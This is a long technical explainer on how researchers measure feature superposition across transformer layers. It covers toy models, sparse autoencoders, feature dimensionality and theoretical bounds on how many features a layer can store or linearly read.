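# Measuring feature superposition density across layers of transformer language models

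## Features, neurons and what it means to write and read

Feature superposition occurs when a neural network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. Each property has its own direction in a vector space, and the directions overlap. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the computations inside trained networks, suspect that superposition is common in transformer language models. It is also their leading explanation for why individual parts of these models are so hard to understand.

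"Superposition density" is a looser term for how crowded that space is. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and the crowding may change from one layer to the next. Nobody has a list of the properties a trained model represents, so researchers can't simply count them layer by layer. They use indirect measures instead, which do not all measure the same thing.

### One layer of a transformer

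A transformer language model takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, d is 2,304. This vector is the first value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

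Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another. The MLP, or feed-forward block, works on each position by itself. With X as the stream entering the layer, the usual current arrangement, which *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) sets out in full, is

Y = X + Attention(norm(X))

Z = Y + MLP(norm(Y))

where "norm" rescales each token's vector to a standard size. The plus signs are the important part. Neither block replaces the stream; each adds a vector to it. The stream at any depth is therefore the plain sum of the token's first vector and everything that earlier layers have added, which is why Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

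An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head reads from the residual stream through three matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much weight each earlier token gets when the head updates the current one, and the value matrix determines what information the head copies from those tokens. An output matrix then adds the result to the residual stream. Each head works in a small subspace, often 64 or 128 dimensions.

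Most of the measurements concern neurons, which make up the MLP. In the simplest design, a neuron has two weight vectors, w_in and w_out, each d numbers long. It reads from the stream by taking the dot product of the stream with w_in. It then passes the result through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and writes to the stream by adding w_out scaled by the function's output.

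Current models mostly use gated neurons, which have a second input vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe the version in Llama and OLMo, SwiGLU; Gemma uses a close relative, GeGLU. The neuron takes two dot products with the normalised stream x, namely g = w_gate · x and u = w_in · x. Its activation is

a = Swish(g) × u

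and it adds a × w_out to the stream. Swish(g) is g times a number between 0 and 1, close to 1 when g is large and close to 0 when g is very negative. So with g = 3 and u = 2 the activation is about 5.7. With g = 3 and u = −2 it is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its output vector where before it added it. With g = −3 and u = 2 the gate is nearly shut and the activation is only about −0.3.

A gated neuron thus has no single input direction, and papers differ in which one they use. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses w_gate in its experiments. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, use w_in + w_gate when u is positive and w_in − w_gate when it is negative, and treat each neuron as two units, one per sign. Their choice is plausible because, when g is large, a is close to g × u, which equals ¼[(g + u)² − (g − u)²], so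 a strong positive activation needs a large g + u. The choice affects how many neurons are counted as reading a given direction. The two input vectors are usually close to perpendicular, so if they have equal length, a direction that matches w_gate perfectly has a cosine of only about 0.71 with the sum. With a threshold of 0.8, that neuron would be counted if the input direction is w_gate but not if it is the sum.

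Because the residual stream is a sum, a neuron in layer 3 connects directly to a neuron in layer 20, with strength equal to the dot product of the first neuron's output vector and the second's input vector. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. They also point out that far more neurons use the stream than it has dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model there are 100 neurons per dimension in earlier layers and another 100 in later layers.

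### Features, superposition and interference

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that the text is in French or that the current word names a month. Attempts to make this loose definition precise have had little success. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) considers three alternatives. The first counts any function of the input, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people can understand, which excludes anything a network discovers before people do. The third counts any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The paper uses the third, while noting that it is slightly circular.

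Most measurements add an assumption, the linear representation hypothesis: a feature corresponds to a direction, and the activation vector is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. With n features this reads

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i on this token and wᵢ is its fixed direction in d dimensions. Evidence from probing and steering supports this for many concepts. It probably does not hold for all of them.

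If n is no larger than d, all the directions can be at right angles, and a dot product with wᵢ (taken to have length 1) returns fᵢ exactly. If n is larger than d, some directions have to overlap, and the same dot product returns

wᵢ · x = fᵢ + the sum, over every other feature j, of (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ

Interference is the sum of what other active features contribute to the readout of a given feature. If two feature directions have a cosine of 0.1 and the second feature is active at strength 5, a readout of the first gives 0.5 even when the first feature is absent.

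This interference is tolerable for two reasons. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d, so the overlaps can be small. And if features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one token, most terms in the sum are zero, and a nonlinearity such as ReLU can remove the small remainder. Interference can even help. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network trained to compress lists of the words occurring in stretches of Wikipedia text. The directions for "December" and "Christmas" came to overlap, and since the words tend to occur together, activity on one helped the network reconstruct the other correctly.

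Prieto and colleagues also give a clear definition of superposition. A set of features is in superposition if every feature's direction overlaps with that of at least one other in the set, and if a single decoder can recover the value of each feature to within a stated error. Whether a set meets the second condition depends on the decoder. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features, each present with probability p, are stored in one dimension as x = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU decoder takes the positive part of x as f₁ and the negative part as f₂, and it errs only when both features are present. At p = 1% it recovers 99% of the variance of each feature, while the best linear decoder recovers 50% at any p. The same layer can therefore hold two usable features per dimension or none, depending on the decoder.

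### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition in an MLP's activations makes such neurons unavoidable, since there are more features than neurons. But polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition, so counting them does not measure it.

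If two neurons represent two features and each feature has its own neuron, the feature directions are w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron's value is now 0.71f₁ − 0.71f₂ and the second's is 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂. Each neuron responds to both features, so both look polysemantic. But the two directions are still at right angles, since their dot product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. The features therefore don't interfere, and a readout along either direction still returns its feature exactly. Rotating back restores the original arrangement. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue for defining superposition by the directions of features rather than the responses of neurons. A third feature in the same plane would interfere with at least one of the others, since no third direction can be at right angles to both.

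We should expect a rotation like this in the residual stream, because nothing ties the features there to particular coordinates. Rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's output. MLP layers, by contrast, apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so training can favor features that align with individual neurons.

Training can still produce neurons that respond to several features, even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. The polysemantic solution therefore has the lower loss, although a single on-off neuron has no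 overlapping directions. A forum post, *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, describes a small network that learns to multiply two numbers x and y. The natural method uses x + y and x − y, so the neurons respond to both inputs even though the problem has only two dimensions.

According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a real language model comes from superposition and how much comes from causes like these.

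### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and their latents

If neurons are the wrong units to count, researchers need another way to find feature directions. They usually train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of the first. Its encoder multiplies an activation vector x by a matrix, adds a bias and applies ReLU or a similar function to produce a long list z of mostly zero values. Its decoder multiplies z by another matrix to rebuild x. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector, and z is kept sparse either by adding a penalty on its size or by keeping only its k largest entries. Each entry of z is a latent, the matching column of the decoder matrix is that latent's direction, and the average number of latents active per token is the L0. Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents to a layer of 512 neurons.

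A transcoder is built like an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It therefore approximates the MLP's computation, whereas an SAE only reconstructs a vector. Each transcoder latent has an encoder vector that reads from the residual stream and a decoder vector that writes to it, so it can be compared directly with a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski also use the comparison in reverse, since an MLP that keeps only its most active neurons on each token is itself a narrow transcoder.

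An SAE latent is only a candidate feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of SAE on artificial data whose true features were known. The data contained 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each sample and some active far more often than others. Each SAE had exactly the right number of latents and the right L0, and all four explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them found only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them the most frequent ones, and the best found 43%. On activations from real models, the paper compared trained SAEs with versions whose directions or firing patterns were fixed at or near random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on an automated interpretability test, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAEs, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 on a test of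 whether single latents track known concepts. Good scores therefore do not establish that a latent is a real feature, though these results do not imply that every latent is arbitrary.

The problem is worse for counting features, because the researcher picks the number of latents before training, commonly 32 times d. Dividing that number by d only gives back the ratio the researcher chose. A second training run also doesn't always find the same latents. In one series of transcoders from Shabalin and Piotrowski, about 9,800 of the 32,000 latents in one dictionary had a close match in another run, as did about 22,000 in a dictionary of a million.

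### Four quantities called density

The literature has no agreed definition of superposition density. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that are all called "capacity". At least four kinds of measurement could be called "density", and they have different prerequisites.

| Quantity | What it counts | What one needs to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension | Usable features n, divided by d | The feature directions, the decoder, and the error one allows |
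| Firing rate | The share of tokens on which one feature, latent or neuron is active | A sample of text and a cut-off for "active"; for a latent, a trained SAE or transcoder |
| Write density and read density | For one direction: the share of earlier units that write along it, and the share of later units that read from it | The model's weights, the convention for a neuron's input direction, and a threshold for alignment |
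| Share of connections that matter | The virtual weights whose removal would noticeably change the model's output or its loss | A set of units to connect, ideally features, and the data on which to measure the change |

The first is superposition proper, where a value above 1 means that features outnumber dimensions. It is also the hardest to obtain, because it requires a list of the features, which is missing. Feature dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension that a single feature has to itself, is hard to obtain for the same reason.

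SAE researchers usually use "density" to mean firing rate. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. This sense is almost the opposite of the first one. Superposition causes little interference when features fire rarely, so a layer full of frequently firing features probably has room for fewer of them. Sun and colleagues also found that dense latents tend to come in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Each pair lies along a single line, which is another reason a count of latents can overstate the number of features.

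Write density and read density are working definitions, not established terms. For a direction r at some layer, write density is the fraction of earlier units whose output vector has a cosine with r beyond a threshold. Read density is the same fraction for later units and their input vectors. The advantage of both is that they can be computed from the weights alone, without any text, and without an SAE if r is a neuron's own vector. However, the threshold is a free choice, and if it is low, some units will pass by chance. Another choice is whether a negative cosine such as −0.6 counts as alignment. This matters for gated neurons, which can add or subtract the same output vector.

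The connection between two aligned units may also do nothing, for example if one writes along a direction that the other reads but the two are never active on the same text. The fourth quantity is an attempt to measure the connection's effect. In the one-layer model studied in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the prediction loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), and some of the largest virtual weights did nothing useful.

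## Toy models where the true features are known

Features per dimension is easy to calculate for a network whose features the researchers chose. Elhage and colleagues trained such networks for *Toy Models of Superposition*, and most later work on feature geometry builds on theirs. Each network is trained only to compress a long list of numbers into a short vector and then reconstruct the list.

### The network and its loss

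The input is a list f of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so p is the feature's firing rate. The network multiplies the list by a matrix W with d rows and n columns, where d is smaller than n. The result is the hidden vector x = Wf, the same weighted sum of directions that the linear representation hypothesis assumes for a language model, with wᵢ as the i-th column of W. Here the sum holds exactly, and the feature directions are sitting in W for anyone to inspect. The output step uses the same matrix again, transposed:

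f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

The network computes f̂ᵢ, its estimate of feature i, by taking the dot product of x with wᵢ, adding a bias bᵢ and applying the ReLU. Training minimises the squared errors (fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)², weighted by each feature's importance.

The baseline model has no ReLU. It gives each of the d most important features its own dimension and drops the rest, however rare the features are. Suppose only feature i is active, at strength 1. The dot product for another feature j is wⱼ · wᵢ, but the correct output is 0. In a linear network, the square of that dot product adds to the loss whether it is positive or negative, and representing more than d features never lowers the total loss. With a ReLU, a negative dot product becomes the correct 0. A slightly negative bias can also bring a small positive dot product to 0, although it lowers the outputs for active features too.

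That argument covers inputs with one active feature. When several fire at once, their interference adds up and distorts the readings of the active features, where the ReLU can't remove it. The benefit therefore depends on how often features fire alone. With 20 features, about 91% of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one when p = 1%, but fewer than 1% do when p = 30%.

Elhage and colleagues trained a ReLU network to represent 20 features in 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were always active, the network represented only five, as a linear network does. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them. The less important features shared dimensions first, initially in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions, and the sharing then spread to the more important ones. A larger network with 80 features and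 20 dimensions behaved similarly, and several outside groups replicated the basic results. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction loss that are tight when features are very rare.

### Two features in one dimension

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, the smallest case in which superposition can occur. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the firing rate from 100% down to 1%. They compared the trained networks with three candidate solutions: keep only the first feature, W = [1, 0]; keep only the second, W = [0, 1]; or store both in opposite directions, W = [1, −1]. The best candidate changes abruptly as importance and firing rate vary. In a comment published with the paper, Tom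 McGrath solved the case without biases exactly and found that when both features are common and important, the two weights can also settle near the same value, about 0.71, and the network then confuses the features.

The opposite-directions solution is the two-in-one example from Shi and colleagues, x = f₁ − f₂, with independent features that are either 0 or 1. Its scores are easy to derive. The ReLU readout is wrong only when both features are present, because x is then 0, just as it is when neither is. That happens with probability p². The mean squared error for each feature is therefore p², and the variance of each feature is p(1 − p). The share of variance that the readout recovers is

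R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This falls from 0.99 at p = 1% to 0.89 at p = 10% and 0 at p = 50%.

For the best linear readout, R² is the squared correlation between f₁ and x. Their covariance is p(1 − p) and the variance of x is 2p(1 − p), which gives

R² = [p(1 − p)]² / (p(1 − p) × 2p(1 − p)) = 1/2

The firing rate p cancels out, so rarity doesn't help a linear readout, which can't filter out the −1 that appears whenever the second feature fires alone. The ReLU readout is better than the linear one only when p is below 1/3. The same threshold applies when comparing the ReLU readout with storing one feature perfectly and guessing the average value for the other.

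The independence assumption matters as much as the firing rate. If q is the probability that both features fire, the ReLU readout recovers each feature with R² = 1 − q/(p(1 − p)). With the firing rate p fixed at 10%, features that never fire together give R² = 1. If half of each feature's firings coincide with the other's, R² falls to 0.44. If they always fire together, x is always 0 and R² is −0.11, which is worse than always predicting the feature's mean. The number of usable features in the dimension therefore ranges from two to none, even though the directions and firing rates are the same in every case.

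No decoder can tell two inputs apart if they produce the same hidden vector. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, where every pair has a dot product of −1/2. A ReLU readout recovers any single active feature exactly. With two features active at strength 1, it returns 0.5 for each. With all three active equally, the directions sum to zero, so the hidden vector is the same as for an empty input.

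### Feature dimensionality and the pentagon

To describe how features divide up a layer, Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all features, including i. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature. The denominator measures how much all the features, taken together, use its direction. A feature at right angles to every other has Dᵢ = 1. In an opposed pair each feature has Dᵢ = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and a feature that the network ignores has a value near 0.

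Five features in two dimensions make a good test. With equal importance and p = 5%, training arranges them as a regular pentagon. Take the five vectors to have length 1. Each has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with dot product 0.309, and two more distant vectors at 144 degrees, with dot product −0.809. The squares are 0.095 and 0.655, so

Dᵢ = 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655) = 1/2.5 = 2/5

The five values add up to 2, the number of dimensions.

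For n unit vectors in d dimensions, the squared dot products over all ordered pairs of different vectors total at least n(n − d)/d. The matrix of these dot products, WᵀW, has n ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to n. At most d of them are nonzero, so their squares sum to at least n²/d. That sum equals the total of all squared entries of the matrix, and subtracting the n on the diagonal leaves n²/d − n. For the pentagon, this bound is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. Each feature contributes 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 1.5, so the five features total 7.5, the least total squared overlap possible for five unit vectors in a plane.

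The pentagon still has some positive overlap between neighbouring features. If one feature fires at strength 1, its two neighbours each get 0.31 before the bias is added. The trained networks have a negative bias that, together with the ReLU, removes this interference, and slightly longer vectors to compensate for the bias. Making one of the five features fire more often pushes the others away from it. Making it rarer lets them move closer, until eventually the pentagon collapses into two opposed pairs and the network drops the fifth feature.

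In a network with 400 equal features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the dimensionalities bunch at a handful of fractions:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dᵢ | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1.5 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 1.33 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 2.5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 2.67 |

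The 30 dimensions split into small perpendicular subspaces, each holding one of these shapes. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Spectral Superposition*. They trained 3,200 networks with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, and in nearly all of them the dimensionalities summed to about d. They prove that if the sum equals d exactly, the features must fall into groups in perpendicular subspaces, with each group spread evenly over its own subspace. When the vectors in a group have equal length, Dᵢ is the number of dimensions in the group's subspace divided by the number of features in the group. The fit is loosest for very rare features.

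This makes the sum of the Dᵢ useless as a measure of crowding, since it comes to about d whether or not the layer is packed. The individual shares do vary. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) calls the same quantity "capacity", proves that it can never sum to more than d, and examines how it is divided among features. Its toy network differs in that it has to compute a weighted sum of the squares of its inputs. At the lowest loss, features above some importance λ get a full dimension each, features below 2λ/(k − 1) get nothing, and those in between get part of one. Here k is the kurtosis, a measure of how much a feature's variance comes from rare large values. If k is 3 or less, every feature gets either a full dimension or nothing.

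For a feature that is usually 0 and otherwise takes a fixed size with either sign, k = 1/p. At p = 25% the sharing zone runs only from 0.67λ to λ, but at p = 1% it runs from 0.02λ to λ. The shapes differ from before, however, because this network tends to put its sharing features in one large, less regular block. The neat fractions in the table therefore probably depend partly on the particular network that produced them, as Elhage and colleagues suspected.

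Networks can treat features unequally even when the features are identical. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, gave 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active at a time, to networks of different widths. Narrow networks represented some of the features and left the others with vectors of almost zero length. Wider networks represented more, and networks above a certain width, which depends mainly on how many features are active at once, represented all of them. Every network represented more features than its width d, and the ratio of represented features to d peaked near the width where all of them were first represented. When firing rates differed, the more frequent features were represented at smaller widths and took up more space.

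### Counting only the features a decoder can read

Dᵢ depends only on W, so it is a limited measure of how well features can be read. For independent features with equal variance, Scherlis and colleagues point out, it is also the squared correlation between feature i and its own linear readout, which explains the 1/2 in the two-in-one example. But the formula ignores the ReLU, and because it squares every overlap, it treats harmless negative overlaps the same as harmful positive ones. For example, four features in a plane all have Dᵢ = 1/2 whether they form two perpendicular opposed pairs or lie at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. With one feature active and no bias, a ReLU reads every feature correctly in the first arrangement, but in the second at least one absent feature reads 0.71 instead of 0.

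The newer definitions therefore make the decoder explicit. Prieto and colleagues, whose definition requires both overlap and recoverability, say a feature is in linear superposition if some linear decoder recovers it to within the allowed error ε, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder does. Shi and colleagues define the packing degree as the size of the largest set of features that meets the definition with a single decoder of a given type, divided by d. In the two-in-one case with ε = 0.1, the packing degree is 2 for a ReLU decoder as long as p is below about 9%, and 0 for linear decoders. A layer that stores d features at right angles also scores 0, since none of them overlap, so a score of 0 does not mean the layer is empty. The measure is informative mainly when it exceeds 1.

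The choice of decoder can greatly change the feature count on realistic data. Prieto and colleagues trained their word-list network, which uses the same architecture as the toy model, on 10,000 words with 800 hidden dimensions. Using a recovery score of 0.5 as the cut-off, they found 522 words in linear superposition and another 4,073 in non-linear superposition. Counting only the first group gives 0.65 words per dimension, and counting both gives 5.7. The cut-off is lenient, and a stricter one would lower both figures.

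Dᵢ also fails to predict linear recovery when words are correlated. A linear decoder recovered the twelve months with R² = 0.98 even though no two of their directions were at right angles, because the words that usually occur with each month contribute to its decoded value. "Beatles" and the band members' surnames scored above 0.5 on real text but close to zero when the network saw only one of them. Linear recovery of these features therefore depends on which words occur together, and no formula in W alone can account for that.

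### Why the formula fails in a language model

The formula can't be applied directly to a slightly more realistic toy network, even though its features are known. Elhage and colleagues trained one to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 ReLU neurons. Common features got their own neurons, while rarer features shared them, and many neurons ended up with one strong feature and a few weak ones. As in a transformer's MLP, the weights into the neurons are separate from the weights out of them, so a feature no longer has a single column wᵢ to put into the formula.

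The larger obstacle is that nobody knows the features of a language model. Computing Dᵢ requires the direction of feature i and of every other feature that overlaps with it, and computing the packing degree also requires their values on a sample of text. Researchers can observe only the vector x, so they have to estimate the directions first. For example, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) extracts features with sparse autoencoders before applying an entropy-based count.

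Applying the formula for Dᵢ directly to an SAE's decoder columns would not work well. The values can't sum to more than d, so the average over a dictionary of 32d latents is at most 1/32, whatever the layer contains. Errors in the dictionary also distort individual values. If the SAE splits one isolated feature into two latents with the same direction, each gets 1/2 where the true value is 1. Latents that point in opposite directions, like the dense pairs that Sun and colleagues found, have the same effect. Missing features have the reverse effect. If the SAE finds only one member of an opposed pair, that feature's Dᵢ rises from 1/2 to 1, as if it had a dimension to itself.

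## How many features a layer has room for

The width of the residual stream limits how many features a layer can hold, and researchers can derive such limits without knowing what the features are. The limits depend mainly on the number of dimensions d, the number of features n, and k, the largest number of features active on any one token. Published limits often seem to contradict each other, but Shi and colleagues point out that they usually differ in the decoder they allow, the inputs they cover or the error they accept.

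### Storing features and reading them

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. The first is that a layer stores its features as a weighted sum of directions. The second is that a later layer can recover each feature's value fᵢ from the activation vector x with a single dot product, bᵢ · x ≈ fᵢ, where bᵢ is a fixed probe vector.

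If the network only has to store the features, a width of about k log(n/k) is enough. This result comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. To recover the features, a decoder searches all the lists of feature values that would produce x for the one with the smallest total strength, which a neuron can't do.

For linear reading, Garg and colleagues prove that a width of order k² log n is enough and that a width of order (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary. The number of features can still grow exponentially with d, but the required width now grows roughly as k².

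The proof that k² log n dimensions are enough uses random directions, with each direction serving as its own probe. If every pair of directions has a cosine below ε/k, then k active features cause an error below ε. The cosines between random directions are all below μ once d is a few times (log n)/μ², which is a few times k² (log n)/ε² when μ = ε/k.

To prove the other bound, Garg and colleagues use the n × n matrix of dot products between probes and directions. This matrix should be close to the identity, but its rank is at most d, and a low-rank matrix with ones on the diagonal must have some large entries elsewhere. If d is too small, some probe picks up more than ε/k from each of at least 2k other features. At least half of those errors have the same sign, so an input that activates k of these features pushes the total error above ε. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the probes can reduce the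 required width by a constant factor, as it did when two features shared one dimension, but doesn't change how that width grows.

The table shows the widths for a million features, with natural logarithms and every constant set to one. It illustrates only the growth rates and does not predict any model's capacity.

| Active at once (k) | Storing: k ln(n/k) | Linear reading, necessary: (k²/ln k) ln(n/k) | Linear reading, sufficient: k² ln n |
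|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,380 |
| 20 | 216 | 1,450 | 5,530 |
| 100 | 921 | 20,000 | 138,000 |

On these figures, a model with d = 2,304, like Gemma-2-2B, could store a million features with 100 of them active, but the limit for reading them all linearly is somewhere between 13 and 27 active features. Going from a million features to a billion raises the last column by half, while doubling k quadruples it. However, the real constants are not close to one. With the explicit constants in the random construction, k = 20 and an error of 0.5 require about 91,000 dimensions, not 5,530.

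These limits also cover every combination of k features, including combinations that never occur in text. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks instead what happens for one fixed set of active features when the directions are random. The interference terms then have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum grows like √k instead of k. Without other noise, a width of

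d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

keeps every readout within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For k = 20, a million features, ε = 0.5 and δ = 1%, that is about 3,060 dimensions. But trained networks don't place their directions at random. Prieto and colleagues' network put "December" close to "Christmas", and the interference between features that occur together need not cancel. Vompa describes the link to real language models as speculative.

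One experiment in the same paper bears on whether a middle layer holds features that linear readouts miss. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, replacing the activations with a standard SAE's reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.100. An SAE that picks its latents one at a time, subtracting each contribution before choosing the next, raised it by 0.041. We would expect this if some features were packed too tightly to read linearly. But a different iterative SAE did about as badly as the standard one or worse, so I would not put much weight on this result.

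Garg and colleagues also show that cosines between feature directions can be misleading. For accurate readouts, a feature's direction must be nearly perpendicular to other features' probes, but not necessarily to their directions. Suppose we use the same nearly perpendicular vectors as directions and probes, then add one long vector to every direction and a second long vector, perpendicular to the first, to every probe. All the directions now point almost the same way, yet the readouts barely change. This cannot happen if directions and probes both have length close to 1 and the readouts are accurate, because each probe must then nearly match its own direction, and different features' directions must be nearly perpendicular.

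### Computing new features

Layers also have to compute new features from old ones, which takes more room than storing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies networks that compute many logical functions at once, such as the ANDs of n pairs of inputs. The inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition. Computing n such functions takes at least about √(n log n) neurons, so N neurons can compute at most about N²/log N features. Storing n features can take only a number of neurons proportional to log n.

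The limit comes from counting possible networks. Each list of functions needs its own setting of the weights, and there are so many lists that the weights must contain at least about n log n bits. A layer with N neurons and square weight matrices has about N² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, N must be at least about √(n log n). This limit applies to any activation function, even if only two inputs are active at a time and the network makes some errors. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the limit, with about √n · log n neurons.

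A transformer's MLP matrices aren't square, so it is safer to count weights. With d = 2,304, four neurons per dimension and two weight vectors per neuron, the MLP has about 42 million weights. Setting the constants to one again, n ln n = 42 million gives roughly 2.9 million new features per MLP. This limit applies to networks that must be able to compute any list of functions of a given type, but the features a trained model computes may follow patterns that take fewer bits to describe.

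This is the only limit here that should loosen with depth, because every layer has the same d but a later layer can contain features computed in any earlier layer.

### Tokens as known features

At the input and output of a language model, researchers can list one set of features exactly, because each token has its own vector in the embedding matrix and another in the unembedding matrix. Some models "tie" the two, using the same matrix for both. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, or 7.8 tokens per dimension.

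Liu, Liu and Gore (*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, 2025) use these vectors to test whether superposition explains why wider models have lower loss. They start from the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, with 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions, and vary the degree of superposition by changing weight decay, a training term that normally shrinks the weights. Strong decay produces weak superposition, in which the network represents roughly the d most frequent features and ignores the rest. Reversing the decay to push each feature's vector towards length 1 produces strong superposition, in which the network represents all the features with overlapping vectors.

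Under weak superposition, the loss depends on the total frequency of the ignored features, so it follows a power law in d only if the feature frequencies follow a power law. Under strong superposition, it falls roughly as 1/d for many frequency distributions, but faster if a few features are much more common than the others. Liu and colleagues attribute the 1/d scaling to the squared cosines between feature vectors, which shrink at the same rate.

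They then examined the unembedding matrices of four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from about 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The mean squared cosine between token vectors fell roughly as 1/d, with considerable noise. Every token vector had nonzero length, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the models are in strong superposition. They also fitted the models' prediction losses on four datasets to C/d^α plus a constant for each pairing of family and dataset. The fitted α was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1.

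I think this is decent evidence that the token vectors are spread out, but weaker evidence about superposition elsewhere. An output layer has to score every token, so we would expect the vectors to be nonzero anyway. The squared cosine of two random unit vectors also averages 1/d, and the smallest possible average, (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), is nearly the same when n is much larger than d. At Llama 2 7B's size, the two are 0.000244 and 0.000213, so we can't use the 1/d pattern to tell a careful arrangement from a random one. The exponent describes the loss of whole models, and wider models are usually deeper too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss should come from processing in the layers.

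### A tolerance from the embedding matrix

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, tries to use token vectors to estimate how many features fit in a model. Guha computes the cosine between every pair of token vectors in the embedding matrix. Most pairs are unrelated and have small cosines, while pairs such as "cat" and "cats" form a tail of larger ones. Guha sets the boundary, ε, at the mean plus two standard deviations and treats it as the overlap that the model tolerates between unrelated directions.

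Among 45 open models, 14 have ε above 0.2, and nearly all of these tie their embedding and unembedding matrices. Guha considers the method meaningless for these 14 because their token vectors aren't close to perpendicular. The other 31 have ε below 0.1, including Llama 2 7B at 0.0645.

The next step converts ε into a number of directions. For random vectors, Guha's simulations fit n ≤ exp(dε²/3.03), which allows Llama 2 7B only 277 directions, far fewer than its 32,000 tokens. Guha concludes that training packs vectors much more efficiently than chance. To imitate this, Guha optimised sets of up to 32,000 vectors to make their largest cosine as small as possible, and fitted

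n ≤ d · exp(dε²/1.293)

A version of this formula with four fitted parameters gives about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B.

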